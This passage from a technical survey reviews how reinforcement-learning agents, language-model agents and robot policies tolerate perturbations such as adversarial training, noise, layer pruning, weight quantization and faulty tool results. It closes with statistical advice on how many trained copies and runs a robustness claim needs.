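Adversarial training is a demanding case because it deliberately makes policies more tolerant of small changes to the input. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) examined whether this benefit extends to changes that no attacker designed. It compared ordinary Atari policies with policies trained by two adversarial methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. SA-DDQN penalises the network if a small change to the observation could make a different action look best. RADIAL calculates upper and lower limits on each action's estimated value under such changes, and penalises overlaps that could lead to a worse choice.

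Korkmaz then altered the game images in simple ways, such as brightening, blurring or rotating them, without using any information about the policy. The impact of a change is

(S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S_min),

where S₀ is the normal score, S the score with altered images and S_min the lowest possible score. An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse. The table gives some of the averages over 10 runs.

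| Game and change | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| BankHeist, rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, blur | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

These results do not show that adversarial training made the policies more fragile. Korkmaz reused perturbation strengths that had severely damaged ordinary policies in these two games in an earlier test, so most of the policies collapsed and their ranking means little. The clearest difference favours adversarial training, since SA-DDQN lost almost nothing to blur in BankHeist.

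Korkmaz's stronger evidence comes from varying the strength of the perturbation. When the brightness setting ranged from 3.1 to 20, an adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary policy was barely affected. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained policies were also less robust over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression artefacts, and concludes that making a policy more resistant to an attacker can make it less resistant to natural changes.

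An earlier experiment suggests why blur and brightness gave opposite results. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) calculated the smallest image changes that would alter a policy's action in three Atari games. For policies trained with SA-DDQN, these changes contained less fine detail and more broad patches of light and dark than those for ordinary policies. Training seems to have moved the vulnerability from fine detail to broad patterns. Blur mainly removes fine detail, while a brightness change affects the whole picture, so this shift could make a policy tolerate blur better and brightness changes worse. The explanation is incomplete, though, because RADIAL did not help with blur in BankHeist.

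SA-DDQN's guarantee also does not cover the brightness changes. It applies only to changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Korkmaz's brightness settings appear to use that scale, so even a setting of 3.1 changes every pixel by about three times that limit.

### When training without noise works better

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found that practice with a particular kind of noise was not always the best preparation for it, as we might expect it to be if tolerance were specific to each perturbation. They built simple grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variations. In the basic experiment, one agent learned in the original game and another in a noisy version, and both then played the noisy version.

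The noise affected the rules of the game, not the agent's internal state. If a move normally leads from state i to state j with probability pᵢⱼ, its new probability is

(N pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (N + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ),

where N is the number of possible states and each δᵢⱼ is a random value. Moves can now end in states that would normally be out of reach. Bono and colleagues drew the random values from normal distributions with mean zero and a spread of 0.1 or 0.5. If those figures are standard deviations and negative values count as zero, about 4% of moves at the lower level and 17% at the higher level have such an abnormal outcome.

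Most of the agents were tabular learners, which store a separate value for every combination of state and action. Each trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents. In many of the games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy version than agents trained in it. Results were similar for more meaningful changes, such as letting the ghosts in PacMan teleport.

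The advantage depended on which combinations of states and actions the agents had tried. Where the agents trained with noise did better, the two groups had tended to explore different combinations. This makes sense for tabular learners, which learn about a combination only by trying it. Bono and colleagues also report that the difference in exploration correlated with the difference in reward, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. They define the reward difference in a way that should make these correlations negative, so they may have reversed the subtraction.

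The effect comes from skill at the game carrying over to the noisy version, so it isn't evidence that tolerating one perturbation helps an agent tolerate another. Suppose an agent trained without noise scores 90 in the original game and 70 in the noisy one, while an agent trained with noise scores 60 in both. The first agent loses more when noise is added, but it still scores higher in the noisy game because it learned to play better.

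### The same agents under several perturbations

Applying several perturbations to the same agents gives more direct evidence, but average losses alone don't show whether the same agents do best under each one. In *StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, average success fell from 54.3% to 49.8% when noise affected what the agents perceived, but to 26.2% when the usual rules of interaction changed. A small loss under one perturbation therefore does not guarantee a small loss under another. Even so, if every agent had lost about 5 points under noise and 28 under changed rules, the agents that did best under noise would also have done best under changed rules.

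The ranking of the agents is therefore more informative. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* collects results for six learning methods on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. The table gives success rates in percent, with the share of normal success lost in brackets. The normal rates are estimates read from published learning curves, and each change is shown at the harder of two levels.

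| Method | Normal conditions | Changed colours | Changed camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 (30%) | 16 (81%) |
| SRM | 67 | 37 (45%) | 13 (81%) |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 (55%) | 10 (81%) |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 (64%) | 51 (43%) |
| CURL | 86 | 1 (99%) | 23 (73%) |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 (100%) | 22 (76%) |

Ranked by share lost, the six methods nearly reverse their order between the two changes. The rank correlation is −0.77, where 1 means the two orders are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. However, three of the methods are within one percentage point of each other under the changed camera view, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. If we rank the methods by success rate instead, the correlation is only −0.26. With six methods, either correlation could be due to chance.

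Results were much more consistent between colour changes and moving video backgrounds. The five methods with a reported score under the harder video condition ranked in the same order as under changed colours. Both perturbations alter how the scene looks but leave the objects where they were in the picture, whereas a new camera position moves them. We would expect this agreement if similar perturbations push the internal state in similar directions.

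Models can rank differently on different tasks even under the same kinds of perturbation. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on ten language models on two sets of 25 tasks. It removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the procedures, the earlier context or the software tool descriptions. Every model did worse on both sets, but the losses on one set did not predict those on the other. The model that lost the largest share of its score on the first set, 46.6%, had the fourth-smallest loss on the second. The rank correlation, calculated from the reported losses, is 0.05, but with only ten models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65.

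Xu and colleagues also found that perturbations of the same source of information tended to harm the same tasks. This helps explain which tasks fail together. But because they removed the average differences between models before calculating these correlations, the result can't show whether a model that tolerates missing information also tolerates false information.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, ran an experiment that could address the question more directly. They exposed 21 agents, trained by two methods to control the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, to eight perturbations: three levels of action noise, two levels of observation noise, two strengths of external force and stronger gravity. They aimed to catch problems during operation, so they report how often their monitor detected a perturbation, not how the agents ranked under each one.

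One of their results is nevertheless weak evidence that tolerance of one perturbation predicts tolerance of others. They checked whether each perturbation moved an agent's reward more than three standard deviations from its normal level. On average, this happened in 44.0% of an agent's eight trials, with a standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points between agents. If the eight outcomes were unrelated, we would expect a standard deviation of at most about 17.5 points. Some agents therefore seem to have been sensitive to many of the perturbations and others to few. The evidence is weak because several of the perturbations differ only in strength, and because an agent whose reward is normally very steady will cross the threshold more easily in every trial.

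A broader comparison of learning methods suggests that robustness is partly specific to the perturbation and partly due to general skill. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tested 20 algorithms under 220 perturbation settings. Those that explicitly modelled changes in the environment's dynamics were more robust to such changes, but the gains also depended on the strength of the ordinary algorithm they were built on.

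*Reward Auditor* (2025) studied reward models, which score the answers of language models and do not act themselves. It found a moderate relationship between their vulnerability to controlled changes and their vulnerability to changes of style. The correlation was 0.47 for chat and 0.38 for mathematics, but the mathematics result was not statistically significant.

### A test that could settle the question

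A better test would measure many agents under many perturbations and check whether some of the results predict the others. For example, a researcher could train 20 copies of each of 12 small architectures and apply eight perturbations at six doses, with 50 episodes at each dose. This would take 576,000 episodes, or about 18 million steps if the episodes are as long as Phua's. The perturbations should include lesions, latent noise, capacity reductions and changes in the environment, because testing eight kinds of noise would reveal little about tolerance of anything other than noise.

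For each agent and perturbation, the researcher would find the dose at which performance falls halfway from its normal level to chance. The researcher should exclude agents that cannot do the task when intact. The doses must also be high enough for nearly every agent to fail, which was not the case for B2 in Phua's noise test.

The next step is to calculate the rank correlation between tolerances for every pair of perturbations, both across architectures and among copies of the same architecture. The two correlations can differ because, if one architecture tolerates both noise and lesions well, pooling all the copies will produce a positive correlation even if the copies that tolerate noise best within each architecture tolerate lesions no better than the others.

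Imprecise measurements would make transfer look weaker than it is. The researcher can estimate their precision by measuring each tolerance twice, on separate sets of episodes, and correlating the two sets of results. If these correlations are r₁ and r₂ for two perturbations, the observed correlation between the perturbations will be roughly

true correlation × √(r₁ r₂).

With r₁ = r₂ = 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as only 0.48.

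Prediction for a new architecture is the hardest part of the test and the most useful. The researcher would leave out all 20 copies of one architecture, and use the other 11 architectures to learn how tolerance of lesions, for example, depends on tolerance of noise. The resulting rule would then predict the lesion tolerance of the missing architecture from its noise tolerance. For comparison, a simpler rule would use only the intact score. If E₁ and E₀ are the average squared errors of the two rules, repeated for each architecture in turn, the benefit of the noise test is

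1 − E₁/E₀.

A value near zero would mean that the noise test added nothing to an ordinary measurement of skill, while 0.5 would mean that it halved the squared error. The result could easily differ between pairs of perturbations. For example, a noise test might predict the effect of lesions but not that of a new camera position.

Such correlations would not identify the cause. To test whether margins are responsible, the researcher could train more copies of one architecture to have different margins, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the simple formula is right, doubling the margin should double the tolerance of every perturbation. If doubling the margin doubles the tolerance of latent noise but leaves the agent just as likely to mistake dark red for blue, a wider margin does not protect against all perturbations.

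## What have these tests found in language-model agents and robot policies?

Researchers can train hundreds of copies of a small agent and damage each one differently. Few can afford to train even one large language model, so studies of agents built on these models usually start from one that is already trained. These studies change the model, or the text and tools it works with, and measure how well the agent still completes its tasks.

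### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Software turns the model into an agent by carrying out the actions the model outputs, adding the results to the text and running the model again. Researchers can damage such an agent in many places.

| Part | What it does | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and attention heads | Turn the text into probabilities for the next word | Remove, copy or swap them |
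| Weights | Set the strength of every connection | Round them to fewer bits, or prune them |
| Context | Holds the text the model reads at each step | Shorten it |
| Memory store | Keeps notes outside the model, for the software to copy back into the context | Delete or falsify notes |
| Tools | Search, run code or change a database | Make them fail or return wrong results |
| Other agents | Share the work and exchange messages | Silence them or corrupt their messages |

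In most language-model agents, the context serves many of the functions that a recurrent memory or a workspace serves in Phua's agents. Removing the oldest part of the context removes memory, as masking a workspace slot does, but it also changes the model's input. The model's internal state consists of its activations, and corrupted text affects them only through an undamaged network.

The choice of replacement value also matters for these larger parts. Suppose one of three agents in a team searches documents and reports to the others. If a researcher silences it, the team loses its findings. If the researcher instead replaces its report with one from a different task, the team also receives false information. A team might complete its task without the report but fail when given the wrong one.

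### Removing and swapping layers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so the model still runs when a layer is missing, as if that layer's output were zero. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing a few of the layers made almost no difference, but removing certain others sharply reduced performance in school mathematics and programming. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed as good as before.

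A model may get a mathematics problem wrong because it does the arithmetic badly or because it loses track of a long solution. To tell which, Shrestha and colleagues gave a model 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first piece of its answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, so the lesion had damaged the model's ability to do arithmetic. Jonas and Kording had recommended this kind of narrow test for the microprocessor.

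Retraining repairs some abilities better than others. After losing a quarter of its layers and then training on the intact model's answers, a Llama model kept roughly 90% of its multiple-choice performance but only 63% of its performance on tasks that require writing out a solution. Shrestha and colleagues ran a test more favourable to retraining, in which they retrained all the weights of pruned models on the same kind of mathematics problem used in the test. The intact Llama model solved 79.3% of these problems, the pruned one 0.9%, and the retrained one 51.5% at best, so retraining recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The remaining 28 points are an upper estimate of how much of the score required the missing layers, since more data or longer training might recover more.

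An agent has to write commands and code, so a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well it will work after pruning. But these experiments used single questions, and an agent can often run its code and see the error. Seeing the error might make a missing layer less harmful, but errors might also build up over many steps.

The choice of lesion can also affect which whole layers look redundant. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared copying one layer over another with exchanging the two, measuring how much each altered the model's next-word predictions. Garcia then used each test to choose layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deletions guided by the copying test harmed text prediction several times more than deletions guided by the exchange test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked equally well as guides.

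The layer arrangement a model learned may not be the best for every task. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that running a block of four middle layers twice, with no further training, improved performance on several simple reasoning tasks. Swapping layers was more harmful, especially in a model that reuses the same layers throughout.

### Low precision and errors that the score hides

Rounding weights to 4 bits is a common way to make language models cheaper to run. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 compressed models on 12 kinds of task. Rounding to 4 bits lowered performance by 1 to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10 to 15% on what they call real-world applications, which include simulated science experiments and text adventure games. Pruning generally damaged tool use more than rounding did.

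Longer tasks could explain part of this difference. If an agent has to get 20 steps right and its accuracy at each falls from 99% to 98%, its chance of completing the task falls from 82% to 67%. This calculation assumes that any error makes the agent fail the task, but many agents can notice an error and try again, so serious damage may barely change the final score.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found a clear case with τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to solve the customer's problem. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a phone's airplane mode switch. Gemma-4-31B often tried to use the customer's tools itself, which the system does not allow. The table compares the original 16-bit model with the 4-bit version over 456 episodes each.

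| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of tool calls that named an unavailable tool | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed tool calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Recovery rate after a failed call | 55% | 55% |
| Episodes that ended because of too many errors | 5 | 46 |

The 4-bit agent made far more errors but recovered from them equally well, and the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per episode. Jang and colleagues rescored the recorded episodes with lower limits, counting any episode that exceeded the limit as a failure. The gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points with a limit of ten to 7.5 with a limit of five and 16.7 with a limit of two. The stricter limits are more relevant to agents that delete files or send payments, which may not get a second attempt.

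This was the most extreme of ten combinations of model and task type. Errors rose significantly in only one other combination, from 0.26% to 1.21% of calls, and the final score did not change significantly in any of the ten. Some of the small Freeway agents also kept their scores after damage, but that was because they had never needed the missing information. Here the score held because the environment gave the agent enough chances to make up for its mistakes.

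Jang and colleagues explain the extra errors with decision margins, here the difference between the model's scores for the correct choice and the closest wrong one. The small errors that rounding adds to these scores change only decisions with a narrow margin, usually in favour of an alternative that was already close. The 4-bit model should therefore repeat the original model's mistakes more often and make few new ones. As predicted, only 3 of its 1,646 calls to unavailable tools named a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

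But another Gemma model made this mistake almost as often at 16 bits, in 19.3% of its calls, and rounding raised the rate only to 23.1%, not a significant increase. The error rate before rounding is therefore not enough to predict the damage. The evidence for the explanation is also indirect, because Jang and colleagues did not record the scores needed to calculate the margins.

Jang and colleagues found that rounding weights to 8 bits did almost no harm. But *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that 8-bit rounding sharply lowered an agent's success on HLE, a set of very difficult questions, and made it retry 3.5 times as often. The extra retries took more time than the rounding saved. The two results may be compatible, since the second system apparently rounded its activations as well as its weights, while Jang and colleagues left the activations at 16 bits. A claim about robustness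 to 8-bit rounding therefore has to state whether it covers weights, activations or both.

### Does trying again repair the damage?

Retries help little unless the agent can tell what went wrong. *SteerDistill* (2026) examined steps where a low-precision agent had departed from a successful run by the full-precision version, for instance by trying to read a file before opening its folder. When the low-precision agent retried these steps without help, it found a correct action at only 9.6% of them. Guidance from the full-precision model raised this to 82.3%. The 9.6% does not describe errors in general, because the agent had already gone wrong at all of these steps. But it is much lower than the 55% recovery rate in the telecom tasks, where the agent received a message that a tool did not exist.

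A damaged agent may also reach the same score in a different way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 115 programming problems three times each and let them run their code before submitting it. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved its problems at full precision and with its weights rounded to 4 bits by two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

| Version | Solved without running code | Solved after running code | Total, out of 345 |
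|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 3 | 20 | 23 |

The full-precision agent solved 17 problems without the tool, so it would probably still solve those if the tool failed. The AWQ version might fail on every problem, or it might solve some without the tool if it had to. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the tool from both versions.

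Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model, but the totals are small, so this is only weak evidence that no loss occurred. The largest model's success rate fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, which is almost a quarter fewer solutions.

*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) combined low precision with failing tools. The agents had to look up an order, a customer and a discount and calculate a price. One tool call failed but would work if the agent repeated it. Hu introduced these failures only in tasks that an agent could complete when every tool worked, so different agents were tested on different sets of tasks. With one set of instructions, a Llama model produced the following results.

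| | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when all tools worked | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Success with a failing tool, on those tasks only | 82.5% | 100% |
| Success with a failing tool, counting all other tasks as failures | 78% | 50% |

The 4-bit version scores 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version in the second row and 28 points lower in the third. The two did equally well on the nine tasks that both could complete. The 17.5-point lead came from testing the 4-bit version on fewer tasks, which were probably easier. A stricter scoring rule turned the 28-point deficit into a 15-point lead, because the 8-bit version often submitted a calculation such as "200 × 0.5" where the instructions asked for a number.

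The instructions mattered just as much. On tasks that both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Qwen model could complete, the 8-bit version scored 35 points higher with one of five sets of instructions and 50 points lower with another. Each comparison used only 4 to 10 such tasks, so these numbers are imprecise, but the two extremes are too far apart to be due to chance. A result from one set of instructions is therefore a poor basis for a claim about a model.

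The findings about backups and latent noise in small agents are harder to extend to language-model agents and robot policies. Jang, Mehboob, Hu and their colleagues rounded weights across a model, but none of them silenced a chosen part or added noise to activations while the agent worked. Their experiments can't show whether an agent of this size has a single point of failure, or whether self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda measured one word at a time, would protect it over a long task.

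### Noise in instructions and tool results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models in *AgentNoiseBench* with noisy user messages and noisy tool results. The tests added noise to the agents' inputs, not to their internal state, so they don't measure robustness to the kind of latent noise Phua used.

"Noise" here means realistic faults in text. A user's request might be vague, contradict an earlier one or contain irrelevant details. A tool might fail or return an incomplete or false result. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write these faults, and adjusted its instructions until the faults harmed a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions to generate faults for every model they tested. The test therefore falls between random noise and attacks tailored to each agent.

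On average, noise cost the models 20.8% of their normal score. The table gives the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that four of them completed.

| Model | No noise | Noisy user | Noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with extended reasoning | 87 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 |

Qwen3-Max performed best without noise, but GPT-5.2 and o3 both outperformed it when the tools were noisy. Noisy tools did more damage than noisy users for nearly every model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a confused user means, but has no other source for a fact that a tool should have supplied. That is plausible, but the two kinds of noise may not have been equally strong, since there is no common scale for comparing a vague request with a failed search. Tool failures did more harm than any other single fault. For most models,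 noise in the middle of a task was worse than noise near the start or end.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before acting tend to be less robust, because they build elaborate explanations around false information. However, averages calculated from their τ²-bench scores show that the reasoning models lost less with noisy tools (31%) than the others did (38%).

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, a related team (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce these losses by training agents on practice tasks in which up to half of the attempts contained noise. They increased the noise only when the agent's success rate with noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed the retail tasks.

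| Training | Without noise | With noise | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.3% | 24.1% | 11.2 | 32% |
| Training without noise | 46.5% | 31.8% | 14.7 | 32% |
| Training with noise | 47.6% | 36.4% | 11.2 | 24% |

Ordinary training made the agent better at the task, but noise still reduced its performance by the same proportion. Training with noise made that proportional loss smaller. It also slightly improved performance on tasks without noise, which accounts for about 1 point of its 4.6-point advantage under noise.

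The effect of training with noise depends on how the noise is added. On a set of delivery tasks, Chen and colleagues' full method reached 21.5% under noise, compared with 16.0% for training without noise. When they put noise into every training attempt, the agent reached only 13.3%, barely more than the original model's 11.8%. Similarly, some of Bono and colleagues' small agents did better in a noisy game after learning to play without noise.

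Training and testing used largely the same kinds of faults, including vague requests, failed tools and truncated results. The gains therefore show that training can prepare an agent for faults its designers expect. Leaving one kind of fault, such as truncated results, out of training and then testing the agent on that fault alone could show whether the benefit extends to faults it was not trained on.

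### A robot that lifts nothing

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn by copying demonstrations. In successful demonstrations, a gripper that closes nearly always has an object in it, and the next movement is to lift. A policy can copy these demonstrations by following either the rule "lift after closing the gripper" or the rule "lift if the gripper holds something".

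The two rules lead to different behaviour only when a grasp fails. If one grasp in 20 failed, and a policy with the second rule always noticed and tried again, its success rate would be at most 5 percentage points higher than that of a policy with the first rule. That difference is too small to detect in 50 ordinary trials, but a researcher can see it by making every grasp fail. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun for the same reason.

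Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, ran this test on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to put a named object into a named container, choosing from six objects and three containers. They trained one copy of a standard policy, π0.5, on demonstrations of the task, and another copy with three changes to the data: distracting objects added to the view from the wrist camera, more detailed instructions, and recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot had actually done. Each percentage in the table is based on 50 trials.

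| | Standard training | Changed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 42 | 84 |
| Lifted when it held the object | 94 | 92 |
| Lifted when the gripper had closed on nothing | 82 | 24 |

The standard policy lifted almost as often with an empty gripper as with a full one, so its decision to lift hardly depended on whether the grasp had worked. The other policy lifted nearly as often as the standard one when the gripper was full, and much less often when it was empty. The second row is an essential control because a policy that never lifted would get a perfect score in the third.

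Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations did little to remove the shortcut. The standard policy then completed 48% of tasks but still lifted after 80% of empty grasps. Adding only the random and failed recordings reduced that lifting rate to 44%, while either of the other two changes alone left it near 80%. The retrained policy had seen failures during training, so, like the agents that Chen and colleagues trained with noise, it had practised something close to the test. Liu and colleagues also point out that relabelled failures do not teach recovery, because they contain no examples of a robot correcting its mistake. A robot may therefore use the right evidence when it declines to lift an empty gripper, but still be unable to correct the failed grasp.

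A second shortcut was to reach for objects near the wrist camera. When Liu and colleagues placed a distractor there, the standard policy reached for it in 68% of trials, even though the instruction named something else. A policy trained without the wrist camera did so in only 12% of trials, because it lacked the camera's information, which it also needed to pick the correct object. When the instruction named that same nearby object, this policy picked it in only 48% of trials, compared with 88% for the standard policy.

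Liu and colleagues turned this kind of paired test into a score that needs no robot. They edit a recorded input in two ways, one that should leave the action unchanged and one that should change it by a known amount. R measures how far the action moves when it should stay the same, as a fraction of the size of the correct action. S is the share of the required change that the policy actually makes. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

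2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores its input scores 0 because S = 0, even though R = 0 makes it look perfectly stable. A policy with S = 0.5 and R = 0.2 scores about 0.62.

Liu and colleagues compared 36 trained policies, three copies from each of 12 training conditions, to check whether the score predicts real failures. They ranked the policies by how well each avoided failures in the targeted robot trials. The new score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this ranking, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. The difference of 0.41 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68.

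The new score had an advantage in this comparison because its edits and the robot trials covered the same kinds of shortcut. Also, many of the 12 conditions were versions of the method under test, or controls designed to separate success from the use of evidence. Success might predict failures better among policies that differed mainly in general skill. The low correlation in this group still shows that the policy with the highest success rate can be one that lifts an empty gripper.

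## How many agents, runs and controls does a robustness claim need?

When Phua reduced B1's workspace to two slots, 20 trained copies each played 32 episodes of at most 32 steps. The sample size is 20, 640 or up to about 20,000, depending on whether one counts copies, episodes or steps. The right choice depends on the claim. Someone who plans to use one particular agent needs to know how often it fails, and running more episodes will help measure that. A claim about an architecture also covers agents not yet trained, and running more episodes with the same copy doesn't show how the next copy will turn out.

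### What counts as one observation

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat in a maze. Running one rat through the maze a thousand times measures that rat precisely, but a claim about its subspecies requires more rats. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting related observations as independent. The simplest remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and calculate all statistics from those numbers, as Phua did.

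Counting steps instead of copies as independent samples can greatly change how precise a result looks. With two slots, B1 chose the correct action on 44.8% of steps, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points across 20 copies. The standard error, which indicates how far an average is likely to be from its true value, is 16.6/√20, or 3.7 points. Treating the roughly 20,000 steps as independent would give about 0.35 points and make the result look ten times as precise.

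Extra episodes help only up to a point. If n copies play k episodes each, the squared standard error of their average is

s_c²/n + s_e²/(nk),

where s_c is the standard deviation between copies and s_e is the standard deviation between episodes of the same copy. Suppose these are 10 and 45 points. With 20 copies and 32 episodes each, the standard error is 2.9 points, and no number of extra episodes can bring it below 2.2. Using the same 640 episodes to test 40 copies would lower it to 2.4, although someone would have to train the additional copies.

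Twenty seeds also represent only one design. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies, and the algorithm in general to a species. Phua's B1 agents all share one workspace design and one learning rate. Their results could support a claim about that design, but a claim about workspaces in general would need a sample of different workspaces.

### What 20 survivors can show

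Suppose all 20 copies of an agent survive a perturbation. If a share f of such agents is fragile, the probability of drawing 20 survivors is (1 − f)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Up to about 14% of such agents could therefore be fragile, at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the corresponding limits for other sample sizes.

| Copies tested, all surviving | Share that could still be fragile |
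|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Rare failures are easy to miss in a small number of runs. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents on a simple navigation task with DQN, a common learning method, and about 5% of the runs went very badly. A researcher who did only ten runs would see no failures about 60% of the time, and would then overestimate the average performance and underestimate the variation. They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate confidence intervals in this case, though even 20 runs would include no failures 36% of the time.

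Some of Phua's 20 B2 copies may have failed, because the reported accuracy of more than 80% at the highest noise level could be an average rather than a figure for every copy. Sixteen perfect copies and four that guess among seven actions would average 83%. In the pilot, two of the five B2 copies fell to 75%. If all 20 copies in the main experiment survived, and copies in both experiments were equally likely to be fragile, the chance of both fragile copies being in the pilot would be only 3%. Either the two experiments differed in some way or some of the 20 copies failed and the average doesn't show it.

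To predict how the next trained agent will perform, a reader can use Patterson and colleagues' tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all agents with a stated confidence. A confidence interval for the average describes only the uncertainty about that average, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With two slots, copies of B1 reported both cues correctly in 28.1% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across copies. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 24% to 33%. If the copies' scores follow a normal distribution, the range that contains 90% of them, with 95% confidence, runs from about 6% to 51%. Some of that width comes from testing each copy on only 32 episodes.

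### How small a difference can 20 copies detect?

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, were early to bring power analysis to deep reinforcement learning. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 15.7 (s/Δ)²

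copies, where s is the standard deviation between copies. With 20 copies per group, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, the figure Phua also gives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training with reinforcement learning, applies the same relationship to a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

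Twenty copies were plenty for comparing four slots with two, where the scores differed by 71 points, but far too few to rank the two remedies that Phua tried on B1. The remedies' L75 values differed by only 0.002, with reported spreads of 0.007 and 0.010. If those spreads are standard deviations, detecting a real difference of 0.002 would take about 290 copies per remedy.

Testing the same copies before and after damage takes fewer copies than comparing separate intact and damaged groups, because differences between copies partly cancel out. Detecting a drop of half a standard deviation takes about 63 copies per group with separate groups. By the same approximation, about 13 copies are enough if each is tested both intact and damaged and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8.

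General advice on the number of seeds varies widely. Krishnamachari considers 10 a practical minimum and 30 comfortable, with many more needed to measure rare extremes. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, puts the minimum at 100 for reliable bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by repeatedly resampling their results. The right number depends on how the results are distributed, which researchers cannot determine from a handful of runs. On two of the tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

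Small samples are particularly misleading when the claim is that damage does no harm. Suppose damage lowers the average score by 5 points, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 10. An experiment with 20 intact and 20 separate damaged copies would find no significant difference about two-thirds of the time, and a smaller experiment would miss the drop even more often. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and to claim robustness only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit.

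### Results cut off by the test

Phua's result "L75 > 0.50" is a lower bound. B2 might fall to 75% at σ = 0.51 or at σ = 5, so its advantage over B1 is a lower bound too. Treating the result as a measured value of 0.50 would understate B2's tolerance, and leaving out the copies that never fell to 75% would understate it further. Of the five pilot copies, two had an L75 of about 0.167 and three were above 0.50, so the average is at least 0.37 and the median is above 0.50. A researcher can therefore report the median and the share of copies that stayed above 75%, or raise the noise until nearly all of them fall to that level.

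A time limit on episodes can cut off results in a similar way. In Mountain Car, an agent has to drive a weak car out of a valley, and some agents get stuck for thousands of steps. Patterson and colleagues tested one learning method with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits made the agents look better on average and much less variable, because they capped the number of steps recorded for a stuck agent.

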